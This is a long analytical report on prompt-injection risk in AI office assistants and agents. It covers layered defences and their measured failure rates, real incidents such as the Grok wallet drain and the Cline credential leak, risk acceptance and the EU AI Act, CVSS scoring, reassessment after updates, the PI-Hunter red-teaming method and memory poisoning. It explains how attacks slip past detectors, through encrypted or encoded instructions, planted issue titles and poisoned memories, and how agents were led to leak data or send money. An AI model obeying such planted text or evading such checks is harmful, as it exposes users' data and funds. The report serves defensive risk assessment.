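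The other layers were not easy to repair either. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that early attempts to block the attack's routes failed. Microsoft had a fix ready in April 2025 but delayed it after its engineers found more flaws in May.

### Instructions that become readable after the check

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) describes an attack that the company calls cryptographic context injection. The attacker encrypts malicious instructions and puts them on a web page, along with what an assistant needs to decrypt them. A detector that checks the page finds only meaningless characters. If the assistant can run code, it may decrypt the text, and the instructions then enter the prompt as the output of its own program. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) explains that by then the instructions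 have already passed the security checks.

Attackers have long hidden instructions in simple codes such as Base64. A capable language model can read these codes directly, so a detector based on such a model may recognise the hidden instructions. But decrypting strongly encrypted text requires running a program, which these detectors do not do.

Adversa tested the attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious page, the attack could steal their name, approximate location and chat history without the user clicking anything. The researchers also used the technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini. They told xAI about the flaw in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, though by then it worked much less often on Gemini.

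Several text detectors in front of the model would all miss the encrypted instructions, just as detectors not trained on a language would all miss attacks written in it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, claims more generally that a safeguard in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack located in another. But most attacks pass through several parts. A detector that also checks the output of the assistant's code would scan the decrypted text, though it might still miss an instruction worded like an ordinary business request.

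A fixed rule could stop the leak without inspecting the instructions. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok sent the stolen data to the attacker's web address, so restricting outgoing addresses might have blocked the transfer. Adversa AI recommends tracking where text came from and restricting any tool call whose inputs depend on fetched or decrypted text. CaMeL and FIDES use labels for a similar purpose. Adversa AI also suggests raising an alarm at the suspicious sequence of actions, since the encrypted text can differ each time.

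### Combined defences under adaptive attack

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tested three measures together on two small open models. The measures were Spotlighting, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, and having the model check its own answer in a fresh conversation before releasing it. The table shows how often an attacker obtained harmful content, first with a fixed prompt and then with another model that revised its prompts over up to ten attempts.

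| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| All three measures | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The combination did best in every column, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on almost half of the requests to Qwen. On Llama, the combination's lead over the reminder alone could be due to chance. Jailbreaks are a hard test for Spotlighting because Microsoft designed it for text from third parties, and in a jailbreak the user's whole message is the attack.

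On Qwen, adding the reminder to Spotlighting lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 20.3% to 18.3%. The rate would have fallen to about 14% if the reminder had blocked the same share of attacks as it did alone. Adding a check of the answer then lowered the rate from 18.3% to 9.7%. The reminder and Spotlighting both change the prompt and rely on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the check happens outside that conversation.

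Bayoumi and colleagues also report that 73% of the requests that succeeded in adaptive attacks against Spotlighting on Qwen also succeeded against the reminder. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because 60.3% of all requests succeeded against the reminder, so the overlap would be about 60% even if the failures were unrelated.

An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. It wrongly judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. When one layer decides whether the others run, any harmful request it misses skips all of them.

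*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested longer attacks. An attacking program tried to extract three secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt, making ten attempts per round and developing the most promising ones. Each defence that relied on a model failed badly within 300 rounds when used alone. When the researchers combined these defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and no leak scored high enough to contain a complete secret. This result is more encouraging for layering than the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

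The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Swept AI, put more weight on an ordinary software filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. With the filter in place, the test recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the test counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared unchanged in the answer, and the filter blocks almost exactly those answers. If the model had written a secret backwards, both the filter and the test would have missed it.

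A staged attack can also defeat a combination of layers that looks perfect in ordinary tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) used one to raise the attack success rate against a set of classifiers from 0% to 71%.

### False alarms, delay and cost

Detectors can flag harmless emails, and using several together can produce more false alarms than using one. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. The text classifier raised no false alarms, the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7% of the emails, and the LLM judge flagged 5.0%. Overall, 10% of the emails were flagged by at least one detector. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 14%, so they share some of their false alarms as well as their misses.

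A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem for an office assistant. If one email in 10,000 contained an attack, the detectors would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. Staff would soon stop checking the alarms, and an assistant that ignored every flagged email would miss a tenth of its user's legitimate mail.

The combination that Bayoumi and colleagues tested also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusals would be rarer in normal use. The prompt measures caused most of the wrong refusals, including 60 of the 64 on Llama. Keeping the check on the answer and dropping one of the other measures might therefore reduce wrong refusals.

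That check takes one more run of the model, which produces a single word. But the application has to hold back the answer until the check finishes. In SearchLeak, the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and the data leaked before the safeguard ran.

The direct cost of adding a defence can be small. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) measured one for AI systems that detect phishing websites. The defence added at least 573 tokens to each prompt, which cost about $0.00072, or about $720 for a million checks. It also made one weaker model, Gemma, much more likely to flag harmless websites. An LLM judge costs considerably more than a text classifier. Microsoft also warns that engineers and security staff need to keep maintaining and adjusting layered defences.

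### Higher costs for attackers, or false confidence?

One argument for layering is that it makes attackers work harder. In the first phase of the email contest, teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 failed submissions first, while teams that beat the LLM judge made an average of 506. Attackers with many possible targets may give up, and each failed attempt gives a security team another chance to notice the attacker.

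This protection weakens as attackers automate their work. A person might spend days writing 506 emails, but a program can do it quickly. Bayoumi and colleagues' adaptive attacks took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. Hiding the model's answers from the attacker made little difference. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker succeeded on 41 without seeing the answers and 48 when seeing them. Limiting the number of attempts would probably help more, at least against attackers who cannot practise on their own account.

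Critics worry that companies will trust the layers too much. Aim's researchers describe the safeguards they bypassed in EchoLeak as best practice and say that no customer setting would have prevented the attack. Tests with fixed prompts add to the problem. On Llama, such tests showed almost no difference between Spotlighting and the reminder, but Spotlighting failed nearly twice as often once the attacker could adapt.

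Both arguments are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what a company does after it adds the layers. Suppose the layers reduce the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 0.5%. If the assistant's access stays the same, the expected loss falls by 90%. If the company feels safe enough to let the assistant make payments, and a successful attack then costs 20 times as much, the expected loss is twice what it was before the layers were added. A company can avoid this by setting the assistant's permissions as though the detectors will fail.

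## How do organisations decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

A company that expects its detectors to fail still has to decide which permissions are worth the risk. A law firm and a garden centre could buy the same AI office assistant, with the same patches, and reasonably reach opposite decisions, because a leaked inbox would harm the law firm far more.

### Four responses and an owner

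NIST and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describe much the same procedure for any kind of risk, though their terms differ. For the office assistant, it goes like this:

1. Name the harm. "Prompt injection" is too vague, because it is a cause of many different harms. "A planted email makes the assistant send a client's contract to a stranger" is specific enough to assess.
2. Estimate how likely the harm is and what it would cost.
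3. Choose a response. The company can avoid the risk by keeping outside email away from the assistant. It can reduce the risk with filters or narrower permissions, transfer part of the cost through insurance or a contract, or accept the risk and bear any losses itself.
4. Name an owner, meaning a person with the authority to accept the risk for the company and to withdraw the feature if the risk grows.

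Most decisions combine several responses to the remaining risk. A company might restrict the AI assistant's permissions, insure against the largest losses and accept the rest. Insurance covers only the financial loss, so if the assistant leaks a client's contract to a stranger, the insurer can compensate the client but can't undo the leak.

The NIST report by Quinn and colleagues recommends keeping a risk register, a list that gives each risk's likelihood, impact, response and owner. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, requires risk owners to approve the planned response and accept the risk that remains. The engineer who installs an assistant may know how often the model follows instructions an attacker has planted in its input, but usually has no authority to accept a risk to a client's trust.

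None of these documents sets an acceptable level of risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework explicitly leaves that to each organisation.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The law will require this judgement for some AI systems. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, mainly the companies that develop them, must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout each system's life. They must reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give customers the information they need. They must also test each system against measures and probability thresholds that they chose beforehand. Finally, they must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

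An ordinary office assistant is usually not high-risk under the Act, but a tool that screens job applications generally is. The provider of the CV-scoring tool in David C's example would therefore have to consider candidates who hide instructions in their CVs. Article 9 is about harm to people, so an applicant unfairly denied a job would matter more to this assessment than the recruiter's wasted money.

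These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety law (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, which may define "acceptable" more precisely.

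### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company's office assistant reads 240,000 outside emails a year, and 24 of them carry an injection. Of those 24, 2% succeed, and each success costs the company £200,000. The expected loss per year is

24 × 0.02 × £200,000 = 0.48 × £200,000 = £96,000

The £96,000 is an average over many years. If the attacks are independent, about 62% of years would pass without a successful attack (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62), and each of the others would cost at least £200,000.

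The company could apply a patch that would stop half of the attacks, at least until attackers switch to a variant. Or it could remove the assistant's permission to send data out. Planted emails would work just as often, but each successful attack would cost the company only £5,000, for example to restore a deleted folder or correct a false summary.

| Choice | Successes per year | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
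|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.48 | £200,000 | £96,000 |
| Patch, if attackers never switch | 0.24 | £200,000 | £48,000 |
| Patch, if attackers switch after three months | 0.42 | £200,000 | £84,000 |
| No right to send data out | 0.48 | £5,000 | £2,400 |

The patch is worth much less if attackers adapt quickly. It is also worth less to a company that has already removed the right to send data, because the patch would then save at most £1,200 a year.

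Removing the assistant's right to send messages also has a cost. Suppose the feature saves £150,000 of staff time a year. Removing it would reduce the expected loss by only £93,600, so on these figures the company should keep it or look for a compromise, such as asking the employee to approve each message to an outsider.

### When the estimates are wrong

That conclusion depends on the 2% success rate. Each success costs £195,000 more when the assistant can send data, so the feature stops paying for itself at

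£150,000 ÷ £195,000 ≈ 0.77 successes per year

With 24 attacks, that is a success rate of 3.2%. Few tests could reliably distinguish 2% from 3.2% for attacks that nobody has written yet. In CAISI's experiments, switching to new attacks changed the measured rate by far more than 1.2 percentage points.

The other inputs are uncertain too. If the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success are all half the original estimates, the expected loss without any change falls to £12,000, and the company should keep the feature. If all three are double the estimates, the loss rises to £768,000, and the company should remove it.

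Wrongly keeping the feature costs more than wrongly removing it, however. If the costs without the right to send data are also half or double the original estimate, removing the feature when the risk is low wastes about £138,000 a year, while keeping it when the risk is high wastes about £599,000. A company that finds both cases equally plausible should therefore remove the feature, even though the central estimate favours keeping it.

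### The same average with a much larger worst case

An expected loss also doesn't show how bad a single attack could be. Suppose 99 out of every 100 successful attacks cost £50,000 and the other one, which exposes every client's files, costs £15.05 million. The average cost of a successful attack is still £200,000, and the expected loss is still £96,000 a year.

The chance of the disaster is about 0.5% in any year, or nearly 5% over ten years. A bank could absorb the loss, but a company with £10 million in reserves could not. The company might sensibly pay £90,000 a year to insure against the disaster, although the disaster's expected cost is only about £72,000 a year. It might also remove the right to send data, even if the expected cost alone would not justify doing so.

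Past losses are a poor guide to such a risk. A company that had studied 20 successful attacks would have an 82% chance (0.99^20) of having seen none of the expensive kind. If it had seen none, it would estimate the cost of a successful attack at £50,000 and the expected loss at £24,000 a year, a quarter of the true figure.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters, because an email that has worked once often works again. An attacker with an email that works half the time could send it to 24 employees and succeed 12 times. If this happened once in 25 years and every other attack failed, the average would still be 0.48 successes a year. The company would usually go decades without a theft, then suffer a dozen at once.

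### How often do attackers try?

The number of planted emails is probably the hardest input to estimate, because most of the public evidence concerns web pages. In April 2026 Google reported a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. A program looked for phrases that often appear in injections. Gemini then checked whether each suspicious passage was related to the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

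Most of the phrases turned up in harmless places, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. One website sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the user's files, but most of these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

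Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. If planted emails grew at the same pace, the expected loss in the example would rise from £96,000 to about £290,000 over that year. But two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and Google did not publish the number of malicious pages.

The search probably missed the most skilled attackers. It began with known phrases, which an attacker can easily avoid. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also contains no private email, where an attacker targeting one company would probably plant the text.

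Later reports suggest growing criminal interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are about attempts, and a company would still have to guess how many will reach its own assistant.

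### Two harmful incidents in 2026

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a Morse code post on the social network X to make two AI systems hand over cryptocurrency. The systems were Grok and Bankrbot, a trading bot that could move money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at three billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

Permissions made the theft possible. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankr, the service behind the bot, automatically created a wallet for every X account that interacted with it, including Grok's. A membership token in Grok's wallet had also expanded the wallet's right to make transfers. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that the attacker had sent this token as a gift, and that 80% of the money was returned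 after the attacker was identified. Bankr's developer said that the wallet was controlled by whoever controlled the X account, not by staff at Bankr or xAI. It is unclear who, if anyone, had decided that the risk was acceptable.

The other incident happened after a patch. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had set up Claude to sort users' problem reports on GitHub and had let it run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could plant instructions in a report's title. An attacker could then use a shared storage area to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

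The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. The company then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong one, so an exposed credential still worked. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers.

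The altered version was available for about eight hours. People downloaded it an estimated 4,000 times, according to the blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker had added nothing malicious. That rating fairly describes the damage, but the attacker could have used the same credential to deliver malware to the same people. A company that estimates the harm of future attacks from the harm in this one would be assuming that future attackers will show the same restraint.

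Cline's patch stopped further attacks through the automation, but the credential had already been exposed. An assessment after a patch therefore has to cover what an attacker may already have taken.

News reports also describe much larger losses, but these are hard to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions a purchasing agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders after attackers manipulated its memory. The article names neither the company nor the attackers, so a risk owner cannot tell how similar the system was to their own.

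### Why "no known exploitation" is weak evidence

Microsoft reported no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak or SearchLeak against customers. Such statements don't show that the risk is low, because there would often be no known attacks even if the risk were substantial.

Suppose the company in the example does not know whether 2% of planted emails succeed or only 0.2%. Its chance of a year without a successful attack is 62% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. If it notices only a quarter of successful attacks, its chance of a year with no known successful attack is 89% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. If it initially considered the two rates equally likely, then after a year with no known successful attack it should still give the higher rate a probability of about 47%.

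A vendor has better evidence because it can look for attacks across many customers, but a theft may not show up in its logs. If there were no attacks before the fix, that may also be only because few people knew about the flaw. Once researchers publish the method, attackers can copy the parts that the patch did not address.

### What a severity score measures

Severity ratings can help a security team decide which flaw to deal with first, but they do not measure the risk to a particular company. For example, Microsoft rated SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Copilot, as critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10, or medium, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

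Microsoft's rating and the CVSS score follow different rules. In its published guidelines, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as critical if the user does not have to do anything, and as important, one level lower, if the user has to click. SearchLeak required a click, so under those guidelines it should have been rated important. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, which may explain why it rated SearchLeak critical.

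CVSS combines answers to a fixed set of questions about the attack. For an attack over the internet that needs no account or special conditions, and that exposes highly sensitive data without changing or deleting anything, the score is

3.60 + 4.57 × *u*, rounded up to one decimal place

where *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The click therefore brings the score down from 7.5 to 6.5.

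Reports disagree on the two severity scores. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web found 6.5 in both places. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) still lists 7.5, with a setting that assumes no action by the user. That seems wrong, since the victim had to click a link.

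CVSS 3.1 also rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high. An injection that works on 1% of attempts can get the same score as one that works on 20%, although the expected loss would differ by a factor of twenty. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that quite different attacks on language models get similar scores. It adds that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent an attack that runs up a customer's bill or traps an agent in a loop, and considers the newer CVSS 4.0 better suited to LLM-based systems.

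The published CVSS score is the same for the law firm and the garden centre. Customers can adjust it for their own circumstances, but CVSS has no input for how many attackers are likely to try or what a leaked contract would cost.

### Flaws without a public record

Many AI flaws have no score because nobody has given them a public CVE record. OpenAI's policy (2025) is generally not to assign these records to flaws on its own servers, or to jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour. Microsoft does publish records for critical flaws on its servers, so a customer who compared the two companies by counting records would mostly be comparing their policies.

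Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52%, or roughly 670 records, concerned attacks on AI models or their behaviour. This small share may reflect reporting rules more than the number of flaws.

Researchers may not have a way to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, and jailbreaking 27%.

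The lack of a public record for a flaw matters most when customers have to install the fix. The researcher Aonan Guan used planted text to make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub leak credentials. The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none of them published an advisory or a CVE record. A company still running an older version would get no warning from its vulnerability scanner, because scanners look for flaws with public records.

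Some in the industry argue that CVE records suit applications better than models. NVIDIA says that most attacks on models exploit expected behaviour, so there is no discrete fault to track. In 2025 a working group told the CVE Board, which oversees the records, that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not justify leaving flaws like Guan's out of the records. The affected tools had versions, permissions and access to credentials, and users needed to know which versions were unsafe.

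Practice may be changing. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic released patches and assigned a CVE record after researchers showed that a planted GitHub report could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands.

### Who should carry the risk?

David C's advice to avoid uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk is easiest to follow when the worst case is obvious. A hospital should not let an assistant that reads email from outside the hospital change prescriptions without another check, however rarely attacks succeed in testing. The advice is less helpful for an AI office assistant, where the harm ranges from a wrong meeting time to the loss of every client's files. A company using one might avoid only the most dangerous combination of permissions.

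Vendors argue for using these products while continuing to improve their safeguards. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Fixes on the vendor's servers protect even customers with no security staff. Refusing to use an assistant also costs money, as the £150,000 of staff time in the example suggests.

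Critics reply that vendors choose the safeguards while customers bear much of the loss. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, argues that the SearchLeak patch closed one attack route but left the underlying weakness in place, so customers still have to limit Copilot's access and watch for unusual outgoing requests. An opinion piece reposted by ThreatCluster accuses AI companies of dismissing flaws as "expected behavior" and quietly adding warnings to their documentation. A warning is better than nothing, but it doesn't let customers check how often an attack would succeed.

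The critics are right that customers lack information, but customers also know things that vendors do not. In the worked example, the vendor is best placed to measure the 2% success rate and list the remaining exit channels. Only the customer can estimate what a leaked contract would cost, and it usually decides which files the assistant can open. Calculating the £96,000 therefore requires information from both.

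TS 104 223, the baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the organisations that operate the system, which must then inform users. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, but a customer can ask for the same information before signing a contract. For an AI office assistant, the most useful items would be results from adaptive attacks with a stated number of attempts, a list of the channels through which data could leave the system, and a promise to report fixes made on the vendor's servers.

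If the vendor refuses, the customer can do the calculation with a pessimistic success rate. At 10%, the expected loss in the example would be £480,000 a year, and the assistant would lose permission to send data out.

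## How is a system reassessed as models and products change?

When a company accepts the remaining risk of an office assistant, it bases that decision on the product it tested. A year later, the vendor may have replaced the model, added a calendar tool and given the assistant a memory.

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot had reason to reassess it in December 2026, about eighteen months after EchoLeak became public. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new attacks that, like EchoLeak, needed only an email and no click. The attacks sent stolen data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox where the code ran, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three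 routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. The EchoLeak patch may still have been working as intended, but a test of that patch alone would not have covered saved files or code.

### A test covers one configuration

A security test applies to one combination of model, system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and settings. Microsoft's Outlook fix, for example, depends on the label for external email, so a test with the label on doesn't show whether the fix protects a company that has the label off.

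No vendor can test every possible set-up of a product. If customers can switch ten connectors on or off, there are 2^10, or 1,024, set-ups. Testing every group of three connectors is more practical and takes 120 tests. Three connectors are enough to supply private data, a stranger's text and a way to send that data out.

How long a result stays valid also depends on the safeguard. A mail server that blocks all outside recipients does so whichever model writes the message, so that test needs repeating when the product gains a new way of sending messages, but not when the model changes. Results for a probabilistic defence can change with every new version of the model.

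### Changes that call for a new test

Each of these changes could reopen a path that the office assistant's developer had closed:

| Change | What the developer had closed | How an attacker could get through again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Neither the filter nor the old model could read instructions in a rare code | The new model can read the code, and the filter still cannot |
| New tool | The mail tool refuses outside recipients | The calendar tool sends invitations, with a description, to any address |
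| New connector | Strangers' emails stay out of prompts that contain company files | The customer-support system supplies strangers' messages that nobody has marked as outside text |
| Memory | The assistant loses access to files after it reads a stranger's email | It saves the stranger's instruction and follows it in a later conversation, where it has access again |
| Wider permission | The assistant can open only one project's folder | The same planted email now reaches every client's contract |
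| Published attack | The filter removes every known form of link | Researchers describe another form, although the product has not changed |

Some changes take effect without customers choosing them. Microsoft extended Copilot's memory so that it personalises answers using a person's chat history. According to the notice, reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, administrators did not need to do anything. By contrast, a feature that lets Copilot Chat read several open browser tabs in Edge for Business is off by default, according to Microsoft's *MC1187682* (2025). Administrators have an obvious occasion to test that feature before they switch it on, but they would test the memory change only if someone read the notice and realised that it mattered.

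One update can also combine several changes. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Edge Copilot can now read all your open tabs at once* describes an update that gives the consumer assistant access to all open tabs, a long-term memory and, optionally, access to browsing history. A malicious page in one tab could then end up in the same prompt as private information from another, and memory might carry the page's instructions into later conversations. A developer who tested the features separately could miss these risks.

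### A working cycle

For the office assistant, a developer could organise the work like this:

1. Keep every old exploit as a regression test, which checks that a change has not brought back an old fault. Replay each one ten or twenty times and record how often it works. A rise from none in twenty to three in twenty calls for more runs.
2. Write new attacks on whatever has changed. Old exploits cannot reveal a leak through a calendar tool that did not exist when researchers found them.
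3. Test the whole product before release, with its filters, tools and usual permissions. Include ordinary tasks, because an update can look safer only because the assistant now refuses more work.
4. Release the update to a small group first.
5. Log each tool call, with its inputs and the outside text that was in the prompt at the time.
6. Investigate failed attempts, such as a blocked message to an unknown address. They may come from an attacker who is still practising.
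7. Keep a separate switch for each risky feature, so that turning off outside images does not mean turning off the assistant.

Releasing in stages limits how many people a bad update can harm, but it is a weak test of security unless the testers also send attacks of their own. In the last section's example, one outside email in 10,000 carried an injection, and 2% of those succeeded. A trial group that received 50,000 outside emails would get about five injections, and there would be a 90% chance that none succeeded (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

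Engineers should also test the off switch by starting a task, switching the feature off and checking on the network that the traffic has stopped. PromptArmor found that pressing the stop button in Copilot Cowork did not end an attacker's connection to its sandbox. Vulnerable features also need to be switched off quickly, as shown by Cline's delay of more than five weeks in removing its vulnerable automation.

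Parts of this cycle already exist. OpenAI continues to search for attacks on Atlas, Gray Swan offers a bounty for attacks on finished products, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute conduct outside evaluations. Reports from individual researchers can also change a design. Microsoft (2026) credits reports by Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with helping to improve how it designs memory features.

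### PI-Hunter and its temporary patches

An automated search for weaknesses can keep finding the same one. For example, if an email with a planted instruction is easy to trigger, the search may find it repeatedly and never reach a shared document whose instruction is better hidden. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) temporarily patches each weakness so that the search has to move on.

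Most automated attackers write the planted text. PI-Hunter starts with sources that may already contain planted text, and writes ordinary user requests that lead the agent to it. Applied to the office assistant, it would work like this:

1. A program lists the assistant's tools. It picks out those that read outside text, such as mail search, and those that can do damage, such as sending a message.
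2. A language model writes a realistic request for each source. One might ask the assistant to list this week's unread emails and quote the important parts.
3. The assistant carries out the requests. Another model reads the full record, including the tool calls and the assistant's reasoning, and looks for signs of an injection.
4. The first model uses this feedback to change the requests. It might ask for older emails, or pretend to be a new employee who needs a lot of background.
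5. When an injection turns up, a model applies a temporary patch. It can add the planted instruction to a list of forbidden ones in the system prompt, restrict a tool or cut off the source. The search then continues on the patched assistant.

By default, PI-Hunter starts with five requests and runs for ten rounds. Its patches can be crude because they only have to keep the search from returning to the same email. Forbidding one instruction is enough for that, though it is a poor defence against an attacker who can reword the instruction.

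The table compares PI-Hunter with a red-teaming agent that explored freely, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Recall is the share of compromised sources that the search found. The results are for AgentVigil, the strongest set of planted attacks.

| Model behind the tested agent | Benchmark | Found by free exploration | Found by PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentDojo | 25.5% | 83.4% |
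| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentDyn | 41.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | AgentDojo | 55.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | AgentDyn | 25.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDojo | 51.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDyn | 30.0% | 79.4% |

PI-Hunter did better every time, but it still missed between 17% and 33% of the compromised sources. In these six tests, between 20% and 40% of the sources it reported were actually clean.

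Defences made the search harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, PI-Hunter found 48.0% of compromised sources when the agent had no added defence, 45.6% with Spotlighting, 41.7% with MELON and 29.6% with PIGuard. He et al. conclude that many injections survive these defences. These percentages are not attack success rates, because PI-Hunter's requests encourage the agent to quote what it reads, and the agent may reveal a planted instruction without obeying it. The results can show a developer where hostile text can enter, but somebody still has to test what the agent does with it.

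It is also unclear how much the temporary patches contribute, because the main experiments include no comparison with the patches removed. They do include such comparisons for other parts of the method. Writing a separate request for each source, instead of general requests, raised recall from 19.2% to 48.0%. Choosing changes by feedback did better than choosing them at random, which had a recall of 35.8%. PI-Hunter also found a much wider variety of sources than free exploration did. This would be expected if the patches worked, but the separate requests would also increase variety.

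The researchers have not tried PI-Hunter on live products, where mailboxes and web pages change between runs, and it does not propose permanent repairs.

### What a patch leaves behind

Patching the CoSnitch flaw does not remove instructions that an attacker had already used it to write into Copilot's memory. In one demonstration, Varonis planted a claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A patch in August stops new entries of this kind, but an entry from July stays until somebody deletes it. In its notice, Microsoft describes the flaw as fully mitigated, which may be true, but it also tells users that they have nothing to do, and users who believe this will not look for planted entries.

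Other products have the same problem. *Hidden in Memory* describes "sleeper" attacks, in which a document or web page makes an assistant store a false fact about its user. The false fact can lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have planted memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code, a coding agent. The flaw could let a routine developer workflow leave a lasting injection.

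*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which an attacker can write to an agent's memory, and nine weaknesses that make those channels usable. After a patch closes the channel described in one vulnerability report, the other three still need to be checked.

### Finding planted memories

The simplest method is to read the list of stored memories. In Copilot Personal, users can open it from the account button in the sidebar and delete one or all of the entries, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox*. Notebookcheck expects foreign entries to stand out. An instruction to send files to a stranger probably would, but a preference for one supplier might look like something the user had once said.

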